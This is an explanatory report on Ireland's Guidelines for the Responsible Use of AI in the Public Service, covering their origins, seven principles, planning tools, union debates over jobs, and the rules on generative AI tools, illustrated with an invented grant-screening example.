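# Ireland's Guidelines for the Responsible Use of AI in the Public Service

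## What the Guidelines are and where they came from

The Guidelines for the Responsible Use of AI in the Public Service (the Guidelines) are the Irish government's advice to public bodies on choosing, planning, running and overseeing artificial intelligence systems. The Department of Public Expenditure (the Department), which controls State spending and leads on public service reform, launched them on 8 May 2025. The document is 84 pages long, as Irish Legal News noted in *New public services AI guidelines published*. It contains seven principles; a Decision Framework for judging whether AI suits a given need; a Responsible AI Canvas, which is a planning sheet for checking a proposed project against the principles; and AI Lifecycle Guidance, which covers a system's working life.

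The Guidelines are intended for civil servants in departments and State agencies and, as The Journal reported in *AI can be used to create drafts of government reports* (2025), for people who work in education, healthcare and the justice system. Hospitals, schools and county councils all count as public service bodies, so the same text has to be useful to both a cardiology team considering AI for heart scans and a clerk who wants help with a letter.

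The Guidelines are not law, so a public body that ignores them breaks no statute by that alone, though it may well break one of the laws that underlie them. The most important of these are two EU regulations, the AI Act of 2024, which sets duties according to the risk of a system's use, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations collect and use personal data. The AI Act applies directly in every member state, in phases. In August 2026 the Irish government published a Bill to create an AI Office of Ireland as the central authority for the Act, according to The Anglo-Celt's *Government announce Artificial Intelligence Bill*.

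The Guidelines cover AI in general, including generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt. The events that led to them began with ChatGPT, OpenAI's generative AI chatbot.

### From ChatGPT to a Cabinet decision

In spring 2023 Ciarán Cannon, then a member of the Dáil (the lower house of parliament) for the governing party Fine Gael, asked every government department what it was doing about ChatGPT. The Departments of Transport and Agriculture confirmed that they had used it. Some departments had banned it, and others were waiting for the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises public bodies on the security of AI tools. Cannon (2023), in *Glaring inconsistencies in Government use of artificial intelligence & Chat GPT*, complained that some officials had run trials without any solid expert guidance. He worried most that nobody knew where departmental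 information went once an official had typed it into the chatbot, or who could see it. He wanted a complete ban across departments, but only until the NCSC had assessed the risks.

Cannon, a politician, gave this account in a press statement and did not give the number of departments in each group. But it is easy to believe the basic problem, that each department was making its own rules for the same product.

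The NCSC issued its advice on generative AI to departments later that year. On 3 October 2023 a minister told the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, that this advice allowed new technology only for a clearly defined business need and after a risk assessment. Officials in the minister's department had no access to the application at issue. The minister also said that the Department and the Department of Enterprise had set up a working group that was drafting principles for AI in public services and would produce guidelines on generative AI "in the near future".

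On 9 January 2024, just after the European Parliament and the Council of the EU had agreed on the AI Act, the Cabinet acted on guidance brought by Paschal Donohoe, then Minister for Public Expenditure, and Simon Coveney, then Minister for Enterprise. The government instructed that all AI tools in the public service should comply with seven requirements, from human agency and oversight to accountability, according to gov.ie's *Government commits to using trustworthy AI in the Public Service* (2024). Ireland adopted all seven unchanged from the ethics guidelines of a High-Level Expert Group under the European Commission. Coveney justified the timing by saying the guidance would help public bodies prepare for the AI Act.

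The press release uses "should comply" for this instruction, while the interim guidelines, which the Cabinet approved the same day, use "must comply". Neither text names anyone to check compliance or sets a consequence for failing to comply, so the difference probably mattered less than it might seem.

### The interim guidelines and their replacement

The working group's *Interim Guidelines for Use of AI in the Public Service* (2024) are eleven pages long, six of which are advice. The advice starts with about a page on possible uses of AI, such as scheduling, spotting anomalies in large data sets, and writing first drafts of letters, press releases and briefs. Most of the rest is about the risks.

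Under the Guidelines, a public body was to start by assessing the risk of using AI. The working group gave inventory systems and chatbots as examples of low risk. It considered any use that could affect fundamental rights or people's well-being likely to be high risk, and it listed nine contexts from the draft AI Act, including education, employment, access to public services and benefits, policing, migration and the courts. (In the AI Act as adopted, high-risk systems are those whose uses the Act lists as a serious risk to health, safety or rights, and they are subject to strict duties.) A body planning to use AI in one of these areas was to seek expert guidance, and the working group pointed it to the government's AI Advisory Council. The Guidelines then set out safeguards under five headings: human oversight, bias, data protection and intellectual property, skills, and cyber security.

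Every process that used AI had to include human oversight, meaning that a named person could understand, check, override or stop the system. In a high-risk context, a human had to make the final decision. The working group also made the body using a system responsible for trustworthy AI, even where a vendor had built the system, and ruled out delegating that responsibility. The AI Act instead divides responsibility between the provider (the body that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name) and the deployer (the body that uses it).

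The working group overstated the law when it wrote that under the GDPR "permission must be sought" to use personally identifiable information. Consent is one of several lawful grounds for using personal data, and public bodies usually rely on others, such as a task that legislation gives them.

The interim guidelines gave managers no method for applying them, with no set of questions to work through and no form to complete. The nearest thing was a link to the Commission expert group's checklist, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI.

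The Guidelines of May 2025 filled that gap and were nearly eight times as long. They kept the seven requirements as principles, which Out-Law News, in *Irish government publishes new AI guidelines for public sector workers*, traced directly to the 2024 commitment. The Department added the Decision Framework, the Canvas and the lifecycle guidance, so that project teams had something to use at each stage. The Institute of Public Administration, which trains public servants, was to offer a tutorial and in-person courses on the Guidelines.

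The stated purpose changed too. In January 2024 the working group had offered "guidelines and issues for consideration". By 2025 the aim was to "actively empower" public servants to use AI in delivering services, a phrase the Department repeated in its launch statement, *Minister Chambers launches guidelines on the use of AI* (2025), and on gov.ie's publication page, *Guidelines for the Responsible Use of AI in the Public Service*. Jack Chambers, Donohoe's successor as minister, described AI use in the public sector as fragmented and said that the Guidelines should encourage staff to use it more broadly, according to the Law Society Gazette's *State use of AI to retain human oversight*. Cannon had made a similar complaint, but in 2023 inconsistency was a reason to stop everyone from using AI until advice arrived.

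In 2025 the Department shifted the balance of its advice and gave more practical help, but it kept its cautions. It still recommended human oversight and advised against free tools, meaning generative AI services open to anyone without a contract between the supplier and the public body. The encouragement was not entirely new either, since Donohoe had said in January 2024 that the public service must not shy away from AI's opportunities because of the risks. The list of suitable tasks also grew. The working group had mentioned first drafts of routine documents, and the Department now listed website chatbots, translation, policy analysis, draft reports and algorithms for decision-making, according to The Journal.

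The launch statement gave three examples of AI in the public service, only one of which was already in use. The Revenue Commissioners, Ireland's tax authority, were using large language models (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to route taxpayers' queries. St Vincent's University Hospital in Dublin was exploring whether AI could assist with heart ultrasound scans and so cut waiting times. The Department of Agriculture was developing a system to detect errors in grant applications. These examples support a more modest claim than Chambers's remark at the launch that AI was "already shaping our lives", or the Irish Times headline *Artificial intelligence already in use in many parts of public service* (2025).

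In *Public service Guidelines on the use of AI focus on innovation*, written for industrial relations readers, Sheehan (2025) highlighted another of Chambers's themes, that the Guidelines should be "practical, helpful and easy to follow". The Guidelines are long, at 84 pages, and the training courses were presumably meant to help people follow them.

### What "living document" has meant

The Department describes the Guidelines as a "living document", open to change as technology, regulation and good practice develop. It has reissued the text at least twice. One revision is dated 12 May 2025, four days after the launch. Another file, which Universidad de los Andes in Colombia recorded in a catalogue of such documents, has 18 September 2025 in its name.

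The publication page has no revision history or list of amendments, so it is hard to establish what changed between these versions. The correction four days after the launch probably fixed errors rather than revising the substance. The Department also took a new name during 2025, which would be reason enough to reissue the file. Neither date on its own is evidence that the advice to public bodies changed.

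Changes to the related web pages and guidance are easier to see. In May 2025 the Guidelines and their tools appeared on the gov.ie page under the Department's old name. By February 2026 the page also had an Irish-language version and a link to a separate page of AI resources on the Better Public Services website. By August 2026 the Department was also directing readers there for training and further guidance. In June 2026 the NCSC published security guidelines, *Secure AI Adoption* (2026), which it also promised to keep under review. The government presented them as another practical tool "alongside" the Guidelines, according to the Law Society Gazette's *AI guidelines set out for public sector adoption*.

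The Department and the NCSC have kept the advice current mostly by adding material alongside the main text. So a project team that wants to show which advice it followed needs to keep a dated copy of the Guidelines, and it can't assume that the 84 pages contain all the advice.

### The place of the Guidelines in national strategy

The Guidelines are also part of a longer-running national policy on AI. The Department of Enterprise published Ireland's first national AI strategy, *AI – Here for Good*, in 2021. IDA Ireland, the State's inward investment agency, explains in *Artificial intelligence ethics* that one strand of the strategy, "AI Serving the Public", called for ethical use of AI in public services, with an emphasis on fairness, accountability and human oversight. The government refreshed the strategy in 2024 and added the ambition for the public sector to lead by example, according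 to Digital Watch's *Ireland's National AI Strategy Refresh 2024*. At the launch of the Guidelines, Niamh Smyth, the junior minister for AI, tied them to this strategy and its objective of "better outcomes through AI adoption by the public service". That objective does much to explain the turn to "actively empower", since a list of cautions is not enough to deliver adoption.

Later in May 2025, ministers were already preparing a successor strategy. The Irish Times article *AI strategy for Ireland to be completed next year* (2025) reported that its tasks included working out how AI could improve and expand public services and raise productivity in the State. The Department of the Taoiseach (Ireland's prime minister) announced the finished strategy on 18 February 2026 in *Government Publishes new Digital & AI Strategy* (2026). It has 20 objectives and 90 deliverables. Its main targets for public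 services are to digitalise all key services by 2030 and to have people use 90% of them online.

*Digital Ireland*, the Department of the Taoiseach's strategy, cites the Guidelines as the source of clear guidance and toolkits for public bodies, and calls this "ethical foundation" a prerequisite for sustained adoption. It also promises support that the Guidelines could not supply by themselves: an AI Advisory Unit with technical expertise for departments, fellowships that place AI researchers inside public bodies, and encouragement for all public servants to take AI courses during 2026. The NCSC is to provide a national AI risk assessment, which public bodies can use before they buy or deploy a system.

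Since their launch, the Guidelines, a voluntary text for individual bodies, have become the ethical basis of a national programme with numerical targets. Those targets measure how much of the public service goes digital, but not how many bodies follow the Guidelines.

Also in February 2026, the Office of Government Procurement asked suppliers for information about AI systems, governance and training. This was a market survey, not a competition for contracts. The Department cited the Guidelines in its gov.ie announcement, *Minister of State welcomes pre-market engagement on AI systems, governance and training*.

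### The political direction in autumn 2026

On 13 October 2026, the Taoiseach, Micheál Martin, was due to bring the Cabinet a plan for a new committee, which he would chair, on the regulation and impact of AI, according to The Irish Times' *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee on regulation and impact* (2026). Ireland held the presidency of the Council of the EU at the time and was hosting an AI summit in Dublin that week.

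The next day Martin announced a forum on AI's effects in the workplace and urged critics to focus on the positives. He also said that AI would not cause "displacement" in the public service, as reported in The Irish Times' *AI will not bring about 'displacement' in public service, says Taoiseach* (2026). Eight months earlier, in a strategy with a foreword by Martin, the government had recognised a risk that AI would displace jobs across the economy. Both positions can hold if the State chooses to keep its staff whatever AI can do, but that would be an employment decision that the Guidelines could not guarantee.

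In November, the government wanted to use a €5 billion public pay agreement to drive digital transformation (The Irish Times, *Government wants to use pay deal to drive digital transformation*, 2026). The agreement also provided for new rosters, in some cases over a seven-day week.

Ministers were then told, in a paper for a Cabinet committee meeting on 16 November, that AI should be a catalyst for rethinking how government operates and should improve services and waiting times for citizens, according to The Irish Times' *AI should be catalyst to rethink how Government operates, Ministers told* (2026). This is quite different from the interim guidelines of January 2024, which described AI as a tool to assist staff and "never replace" human capabilities. It is also slightly at odds with the Decision Framework, because it starts from AI and considers what government should do differently, whereas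 a public body using the Framework starts from a particular need and then considers whether AI is the right way to meet it.

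## The seven principles and the steps for adopting an AI system

A public body that starts from a need and works through the Department's tools must satisfy seven principles as it does so. Sheehan reports that the Department illustrates the first principle with a body that wants to process applications faster and is considering an AI system to screen them for basic eligibility. The example is also useful for examining the other principles and the tools, because the screening looks like routine office work but a mistake can make someone lose a payment.

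The figures here and below are invented for illustration. Suppose that 20,000 people apply for a grant each year and 16,000 of them are eligible. The system wrongly marks 2% of the eligible applicants, or 320 people, as ineligible. It also correctly marks 3,800 of the 4,000 ineligible applicants as ineligible. Staff therefore receive 4,120 proposed refusals, about 8% of which are wrong.

### Human agency and oversight

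Under this principle, people must remain able to make informed decisions and control the system. The annex to the *Interim Guidelines for Use of AI in the Public Service* mentions human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command approaches but doesn't explain them. A human in the loop can intervene in each decision, so in the grant scheme a clerk reads every proposed refusal before the letter goes out. A human on the loop supervises the system as it runs, watching refusal rates and complaints without seeing every file. A human in command decides whether to use the system and can switch it off.

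People in these roles catch different mistakes. The clerk may notice that the system misread one applicant's payslip, but probably won't notice that refusals from one county have doubled. The supervisor can spot that pattern but can't help an individual applicant. Neither can do much if no manager has the authority to stop the system, or if nobody still knows how to process applications by hand. A body that screens people for grants probably needs all three roles.

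The interim guidelines required a human to make the "final decision" in high-risk contexts, but how much this protects applicants depends on how many wrong refusals the human catches. If the clerks catch nine in ten, 32 eligible people still lose their grant. If they catch only one in four, 240 do.

A careful clerk could slide from the first case to the second, because about 92% of the proposed refusals are correct and agreeing is quicker than reopening a file and justifying a different answer. Researchers call this tendency automation bias. Werner (2025), in *Ireland Issues Guidelines for Responsible AI Use in Public Service*, lists over-reliance on automation among the risks that the Guidelines address. But a manager can't tell from a general warning whether it is happening in a particular office.

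One way to find out is to have a second clerk decide 200 refused files without seeing the system's answers, with some accepted files mixed in so the clerk can't guess them. At the error rate above, about 16 of the 200 refusals should turn out to be wrong. If the first clerks overturned only two or three of them, the review isn't working. The sample is small but big enough to tell an error rate of 8% from one of 1%.

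Proper review is also affordable. At ten minutes a file, reading all 20,000 applications takes about 3,300 hours, while reading the 4,120 proposed refusals takes about 690. So the body keeps most of the time it saved even if its clerks read every refusal properly, and it has little excuse for reducing the review to a click. (This does leave 200 ineligible applicants to slip through unless staff also sample the approvals.)

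Revenue has built some checking into its use of AI. Since June 2024 its staff have used RevAssist, a language model that answers questions using about 1,500 tax and duty manuals. Ruth Kennedy, a Revenue commissioner, explained in eolas Magazine's *Transforming the delivery of services with AI* that each answer links to the manuals behind it, and that staff must verify the answers and log those that turn out to be wrong. The links matter most here, because staff who can open the source in one click can easily disagree with the system. Kennedy gave no figure for how often they disagree.

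She also suggested that Revenue might one day drop the manuals and let AI assistants answer directly from tax legislation. Staff would then have to check answers against the legislation, which would be hard to do while on the phone with a taxpayer.

Some public servants want a stricter rule than human review. A motion at the 2025 conference of the Association of Higher Civil and Public Servants (AHCPS), a union for senior officials, called for decision-making and performance assessment to remain "exclusively reserved functions of human actors", according to RTÉ's *What is in the Govt's AI guidelines for public service?* But it is difficult to define what counts as a decision. Revenue told a parliamentary committee in January 2026 that it does not use AI for "tax-related decisions", according to the Irish Examiner's *Citizens information website reports 20% fall in traffic*. The distinction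 is fairly clear when a model only sends a query to the right desk, but much less clear in the grant scheme, where the system determines which files a clerk will read as probable refusals.

### Robustness, data and transparency

Technical robustness and safety means that a system should be secure, accurate and reliable, and the body should have a fallback. According to Sheehan, the Department is concerned that an attacker could interfere with a poorly secured system, "leading it to make different decisions or causing it to shut down altogether". The interim guidelines also called for reproducible results. A simple test for the grant scheme is to submit the same application twice and see whether the answer changes.

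Under the principle of privacy and data governance, the body must protect personal data, involve its Data Protection Officer and complete a Data Protection Impact Assessment. Sheehan reports that the principle also requires a contingency plan the body can activate "at short notice" if the system does not perform as expected. In practice, this means keeping enough trained staff to screen by hand for a while.

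Data governance also covers data quality. Marianne Cassidy, the Department's assistant secretary for public service transformation, told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the public sector had run 30 to 40 AI pilots, with results ranging from positive to negative. "The output was not very good if the data was not in good order," she said, according to the Irish Examiner's *Artificial intelligence not the 'the be all and end all'*. If the grant office has always filed withdrawn applications as refusals, for instance, a system trained on its records will learn to refuse applicants who resemble those who withdrew.

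Transparency requires a body to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, such as a chatbot, or when an AI system has generated an output, according to RTÉ's report on the text. The interim guidelines went further and called for explanations suited to the person concerned. Grant applicants need such an explanation more than a notice, because they don't chat with the screening system and only receive a letter. A letter that identifies the criterion they failed and the document that led to that result shows them what to challenge or correct, whereas one that states only that an AI system helped process the application does not.

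### Fairness and accountability

The principle of diversity, non-discrimination and fairness requires a body to look for unfair bias in its data and reduce it as far as possible. The working group noted in 2024 that bias can come from the data, the programmer or the user. It wanted bodies to test in-house systems on data that represents the whole range of likely users, and to evaluate bought systems for bias before using them.

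An average error rate can hide the problem. Suppose that 1,600 of the 16,000 eligible applicants have documents from abroad, and that the system wrongly rejects 11% of them but only 1% of everyone else. That makes 176 mistakes in the smaller group and 144 in the larger one. The total is still 320, or 2%, but more than half of the errors now affect a tenth of the eligible applicants. Staff will find this only if they count errors separately for each group.

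Something similar happened in the Netherlands, where the tax authorities used an algorithm to look for child benefit fraud, with citizenship as one of its risk factors. Rebecca Keatinge of the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) told a parliamentary committee that small administrative errors led to what she described as the blacklisting of whole nationalities. The scandal affected tens of thousands of people, according to The Irish Times' *AI use in public services carries ‘high risks’, committee hears* (2025). By Keatinge's account, the Dutch algorithm could make decisions itself, so the case is less relevant to screening tools whose results clerks check carefully, but it closely resembles what could happen when they don't.

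IHREC has also called it "extremely concerning" that the Guidelines do not refer to the Public Sector Equality and Human Rights Duty, a legal obligation on public bodies.

Accountability, the last of the seven principles, means the public can find a human who answers for the system. In Sheehan's account of the screening example, someone in the organisation "must remain accountable for each component of the AI lifecycle". The interim guidelines gave more detail on how to arrange this. Senior managers were to sign off ethics test cases, and the user manual was to give a named person or email address for ethical issues. The interim guidelines also called for audits and accessible redress.

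Accountability is different from oversight, though the two are easy to confuse because both involve a person as well as the AI system. The clerk who reviews a refusal is often the wrong person to blame if the refusal is a bad one. For example, if a manager allows clerks only 30 seconds per file, the manager should be accountable for the errors they miss.

### Well-being and the dispute over jobs

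Societal and environmental well-being is the broadest principle. A public body must consider a system's environmental impact and anything about it that could harm people's physical or mental health. In Ireland, most of the debate about this principle has been about jobs.

Unions broadly welcomed the Guidelines in May 2025 but thought they paid too little attention to job losses. Catherine Keogh, national secretary of Fórsa, the largest public service union, expected AI to put skilled jobs at risk too and wanted a "worker dividend" in return, such as a trial of a four-day week. Shanahan's *AI use in public services should prioritise public safety and trust* reports that Keogh was also concerned about the use of AI to monitor workers and the public's expectation of being able to talk to a real person. The concern about monitoring complicates tests of human oversight, because a record of how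 often each clerk overturns the system is good evidence of whether review works but also measures the clerk's performance.

Jack Chambers, the minister, replied that wider use of AI was not intended to reduce numbers in the public service. He told RTÉ that staff who did repetitive tasks would do different ones. The Taoiseach, Micheál Martin, went further in October 2026, giving an assurance in The Irish Times that there would be no "displacement". Niamh Smyth, the junior minister for AI, had sounded less certain a few days before. She expected the technology to affect people because in various areas "it won't take as many humans", according to The Irish Times' *‘AI Minister’ Niamh Smyth* (2026). She was talking about the Irish labour market in general, though, so she did not directly contradict Martin.

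Much depends on whether "displacement" applies to people or to posts. In the grant scheme, screening frees about 2,600 hours a year, or roughly a year and a half of one clerk's time. The body could move a clerk to appeals or the phones, as Chambers described, or wait for someone to retire and leave the post empty. In the second case nobody would lose a job, so Martin's promise would hold in the narrow sense, but the public service would have one fewer post. Chambers's reply covers this case because he spoke of numbers, but he stated an intention, not a guarantee. AHCPS motions in 2025 called for protecting current positions, which is a stronger demand than protecting the people who hold them.

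By autumn 2026 the unions were arguing less about whether to accept AI than about who gets a say in it. Kevin Callinan, Fórsa's general secretary, said the union was not "in outright opposition" to AI. He complained that no workers' representatives were among the 30 organisations that contributed to the AI strategy of the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the public health service (The Irish Times, *Workers as well as employers need to feel AI benefit*, 2026). Owen Reidy, general secretary of the Irish Congress of Trade Unions, also wanted a central role for workers. His organisation planned to warn politicians that "catastrophising" about job losses would undermine efforts to improve job quality (The Irish Times, *Union boss set to warn politicians on hazard of mishandling artificial intelligence*, 2026). Callinan's complaint seems fair, since the interim guidelines recommended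 consulting a diverse range of stakeholders and the people whose work will change are an obvious group to include.

### Deciding whether to use AI

The Decision Framework is the first of the tools, and its starting option is to "do nothing", as in any business case. Sheehan reports that the Department takes this option seriously because new technology tends to be expensive for early adopters, and the price falls as more suppliers enter the market. Waiting a year may therefore be the best choice even for a project that will eventually go ahead.

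Besides doing nothing or buying AI, the grant scheme could use an ordinary online form. Many basic eligibility criteria are simple rules, such as a minimum age or an income limit, which a form can check. It can also tell applicants immediately if a document is missing. It will apply a rule the same way every time, and anyone can see why it gave a particular answer. AI is worth using only if staff spend most of their time on work a form can't do, such as reading scanned letters.

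A body that wants AI then considers whether to build it, buy it or use something free, weighing factors such as speed and compatibility with existing systems. The free option presumably means something like open-source software, since the Department advises against free generative AI tools.

Kennedy's experience at Revenue suggests that the purchase price is a poor guide to the total cost of a system. She put implementation at about 20% of the total and maintenance at about 80%. On that ratio, a grant office that spends €100,000 on introducing a system should expect to spend another €400,000 on maintaining it. Revenue has also had to change some models after a supplier changed its product, and it pays for AI by the transaction, so a busy year costs more.

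Building in-house avoids some of this dependence but requires skills that many small bodies lack. According to Gript, a Department of Foreign Affairs official told the parliamentary committee that the department's own staff had developed Ask Finn, a chatbot that helps officials process passports. A county council will more often have to buy a system, and it then needs at least one person who can test what the supplier delivers.

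### From the planning sheet to a working system

Once a body has settled on a project, its team fills in the Responsible AI Canvas. For the grant scheme, a useful Canvas would give the name of the official who can stop the system, the wording of the refusal letter, the groups for which staff will count errors separately, and the number of days the office could process applications by hand.

A planning sheet can cover only the problems the team has thought of. Barry Lowry, the government's chief information officer, gave the committee an example in October 2025. Students at Dublin City University who wanted to start businesses had tried out a pilot chatbot. Its developers "thought they'd taken account of everything", he said, but the students who were serious about starting a business found it patronising and felt it went too far in trying to help, according to the Irish Examiner. The developers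 could learn this only by testing the chatbot with its intended users, which they did while it was still a pilot.

The AI Lifecycle Guidance comes after the Canvas. According to the Universidad de los Andes catalogue, the Guidelines cover planning and design, data collection, development or adoption, deployment and monitoring, evaluation, and the end of a system's use. The NCSC also organised its 2026 security guidelines, *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, by lifecycle stage, so a team can read the two together.

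The grant office would clean its old records at the data stage and test the system on past applications before it affected anyone. After launch, staff would watch for changes. If the government raised the income limit, a system trained on earlier decisions might keep applying the old limit and refuse people who now qualify, until someone corrected it. The office would also need a plan for retiring the system, because applicants may appeal after it has gone and the office will have to explain how the system reached their result.

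Kennedy found moving from pilot to full use the hardest part, "much trickier" than running pilots, which are "quite easy to do". That is a reason to be cautious about the 30 to 40 pilots, even the positive ones. She also described how Revenue built the Department's general guidance into its own corporate governance. This includes an AI agent that drafts new manuals and gets staff about 70% of the way to a final text. Revenue's annual report for 2025 confirms that subject experts review the drafts, and Kennedy added that they are published only after a senior-level review.

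### Comparing results with the status quo

The Department wants public bodies to evaluate AI systems against the status quo, both to improve the systems and to account for public spending. For the grant scheme, this means counting the mistakes that clerks made before the system arrived, because without that count the office can't tell whether the system reduced wrongful refusals or increased them. If clerks wrongly refused 3% of eligible applicants, or 480 people, then even the system with inattentive reviewers is an improvement, because it wrongly refuses 240. If clerks wrongly refused 0.5%, or 80 people, the same system triples the number.

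Revenue's query routing is the best Irish example of such a comparison. Taxpayers send about 1.5 million queries a year through its online portal, and they used to choose the right category only 45% to 65% of the time. With a language model directing the queries, 94% to 97% were routed correctly, a Revenue official told eolas Magazine. Misdirected queries would therefore fall from at least 525,000 a year to at most 90,000. The figures are Revenue's own, but the before and after rates measure much the same thing. A misdirected query also does little lasting harm, because staff can pass it on.

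An earlier Revenue project is harder to judge. In 2018 Revenue began piloting a voicebot for calls about tax clearance. The Government of Ireland's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that the voicebot handled up to half of calls from start to finish and transferred only 10% because it failed to understand the caller. Three-quarters of tax clearance holders managed to retrieve their access number. These results are respectable, but the case study gives no comparable figures for human staff. Catherine Dempsey, head of data management at the Department of Agriculture, told RTÉ that a system that looks for potential breaches of customer data has cut a task from weeks to minutes or seconds. Her comparison with the previous process covers speed, but not how many breaches the system misses.

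AskCI, a public chatbot from the Citizens Information Board, answers questions about rights and entitlements. It uses only verified content from the board's website and can reply in Irish and other languages, according to the board's *Try our new AI-powered chatbot, AskCI*. The Irish Examiner reported that it had received almost 3,000 questions in 1,300 sessions by January 2026, though these figures don't measure the accuracy of its answers.

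Graham Long, the board's chief executive, said that AI does not compare with a conversation in person, but for many people the alternative to AskCI is an AI summary from a search engine. Traffic to the board's website had fallen by 19% since search engines began to show these summaries, which Long said often contained outdated or inaccurate information. The board would therefore learn most by putting the same questions to AskCI and the search engines and checking both sets of answers.

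Ask Finn was still a pilot when officials discussed it at the same hearing, according to RTÉ's *Passport Service, Revenue to discuss use of AI at Oireachtas committee*. The obvious status quo to compare it with is how long officials took to process a passport, and how many errors they made, before they had the chatbot.

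## The restrictions on generative AI tools

The Guidelines contain separate rules on generative AI. These rules matter most for casual use, such as when an official opens ChatGPT in a browser and can ask it for anything without a project team or planning sheet. Ask Finn, AskCI and RevAssist, by contrast, are systems that public bodies each set up for one job.

### The rules and their reach

The Department's advice has four parts, which are easy to confuse:

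- Free tools: public bodies should not use them.
- Access: bodies should restrict access to generative AI tools and platforms by default, and allow it only as an exception, for an approved business case.
- Conditions: no staff should use generative AI until their department has assessed the risks, adopted a usage policy and taught staff how to use it safely.
- Uses: staff may use AI to draft documents, summarise reports, help with translations, and create text, images, audio or video.

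Taken together, the rules let officials use AI to summarise a report, but only with a tool their employer has approved. The Journal gives examples of permitted uses, including infographics for public awareness campaigns. RTÉ's *Government publishes new AI guidelines for public service* covers the advice on free tools, and Albert Sanchez-Graells's *GenAI in the public sector* reproduces the rules on access and conditions from the 12 May 2025 version of the guidelines.

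It is less clear whether the access rule covers all generative AI or only free tools. The wording makes no exception for contracted tools, which a public body uses under a licence with terms on data and security. Sanchez-Graells nevertheless treats the rule as a default against tools that are "non-contracted / generally available", and compares it with guidance from a Dutch ministry. But the Dutch guidance specifically singles out non-contracted applications, such as ChatGPT and Midjourney, on the ground that they generally don't demonstrably comply with privacy and copyright law.

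The access rule also makes more sense if it covers all generative AI tools. If it covered only free ones, its exception would serve only to approve tools that the Department advises against. Under the broader reading, a contracted tool stays blocked until the body approves a business case, and a free tool should rarely be approved. At least one central office worked this way. According to eolas Magazine's *Government survey*, the Office of the Government Chief Information Officer, which supplies the Department of Defence's computers, did not allow AI tools on official devices by default.

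This is an odd default for a document meant to "actively empower" public servants to use AI, since a manager can comply by never writing a business case. The two aims are compatible if public bodies write broad business cases, because one approval can cover a whole department, but someone still has to obtain that approval. Before it launched the Guidelines, the Department told eolas Magazine that it did not use ChatGPT or similar products for official business.

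### From the 2023 advice to the 2026 guidelines

The default predates the aim of empowering staff. The Department took the rules on access and conditions almost word for word from the NCSC's *Cyber Security Guidance on Generative AI for Public Sector Bodies*, dated 1 June 2023, six months after ChatGPT was released. This is why the conditions still refer to "Departments", although the Guidelines are also for other public bodies.

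In its 2023 advice, the NCSC set a general default and separately told staff not to use free, public versions of generative AI for business. In a footnote, it said departments could adopt enterprise versions after a detailed risk assessment.

In 2023 the NCSC also said that staff should not use generative AI to answer parliamentary questions, queries from the public or representations to ministers, or rely on it to "directly create, design or draft Government policy". The Minister for Finance described a stricter rule in February 2025. In an answer published as the Oireachtas' *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he told the Dáil that the NCSC recommended against using generative AI even "to assist in" designing or drafting policy. An official who asks a chatbot for background on other countries' rent subsidies might comply with the NCSC's wording but not with the minister's.

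Three months later the Department listed draft reports and policy analysis among the acceptable uses. This doesn't directly contradict the NCSC, because a report is not a policy. But an official who has AI compare three rent subsidies and draft a report on them has given it much of the work of designing a rent subsidy.

By May 2025, the Department of Enterprise had similarly replaced its July 2023 generative AI policy, which was based on the NCSC's advice, with one that "encourages and fosters greater use". Peter Burke, the minister, expected staff to use AI for research, first drafts and "supporting decision making", according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence to be used in drafting Government department documents* (2025).

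The ban on using AI for parliamentary answers has lasted much better. In August 2026 several departments said that civil servants could use certain AI tools, but not to generate answers to TDs (members of the Dáil) or the media, according to the Irish Examiner's *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*. The NCSC had not mentioned the media in 2023, so departments either extended the ban or treated press queries as another kind of correspondence. TDs had asked about 50,000 questions by the end of July, up 24% from some 40,400 in the same period of 2025. The increase drew attention to politicians' use of AI to write questions, which officials may then have to answer without it.

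There is still a good reason for the ban, because a minister answers to the Dáil for each reply and a false one can mislead parliament. But that risk is a reason to check every fact, as officials must also do with a colleague's draft. The departments' statements are only their own accounts of what staff do.

The NCSC took a different tone in its June 2026 guidelines. It described itself as "fully supportive of AI adoption" and wrote that public bodies must shift their focus from whether to adopt AI to how to adopt it securely. These guidelines are also advisory.

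One of the two worked examples in the Guidelines describes a department of about 500 staff that adopts a browser-based AI assistant. The assistant can access only what a user types or uploads, not mailboxes or shared files. The team starts with the Decision Framework and the Canvas, then assesses data protection and checks the supplier's terms. It writes a policy that lets staff submit public information and working drafts, but not case files, personal data or classified material. Staff must finish a training module before they get access, and a small group tries the assistant for four weeks before the wider rollout.

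The department in the example meets every condition from 2023, so the NCSC has kept the old procedure but now expects a different outcome. It has also changed what information staff may enter. In 2023 it told them not to enter "any government information", whereas the department in the example sorts information by sensitivity. Staff would seem to be allowed to enter a draft parliamentary answer with no personal or confidential data, unless their own department bans it.

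### The argument against free tools

The Department gives two reasons for its advice, both quoted by RTÉ. Any information that staff give to a public tool "could be used in training the model", and free tools "lack suitable management and oversight".

In 2023 the NCSC made a stronger claim about training. It wrote that suppliers would "almost certainly" train future models on users' queries, and that the information might later appear when other people used the tool. "Could" is more accurate than "almost certainly", because whether suppliers train on queries depends on the service and its settings, and some let users opt out. A model also doesn't usually repeat a particular document from its training data, though it sometimes can.

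But opting out of training doesn't keep the information private. The supplier can still see what an official types and may store it with the official's account, where, as the NCSC warned, criminals could get at it in a breach. For a case file, that is reason enough to stay away. It is a weak reason not to summarise a report that is already on a government website, since the supplier learns little beyond the fact that somebody wanted a summary. (The NCSC did point out that a query can itself bring a body into disrepute.)

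The case for a complete ban therefore depends mostly on oversight. When staff use personal accounts, their employer normally has no record of what they entered and can't limit what they upload. After a breach, it wouldn't know whom to warn. It also can't tell whether staff are using only published documents. Probably the best argument for restricting tools rather than data is that a public body can block a website but can't watch each official decide whether a document is sensitive.

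Neither reason has much to do with price, so "free" is a slightly misleading label. A public body has no contract or oversight when an official pays for a personal chatbot subscription, but it may have both when a chatbot comes at no extra charge with software it already licenses. In May 2025 the Department of Transport told eolas Magazine that staff were assessing a free version of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, "under strict controls". Whether this assessment went against the advice depends on the terms that came with that version.

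Self-hosting is another way to avoid both problems. In the NCSC's other example, a department runs an open-source model on a private cloud to keep control of citizens' queries. Although the model is free to download, what people type into it does not go to its developer.

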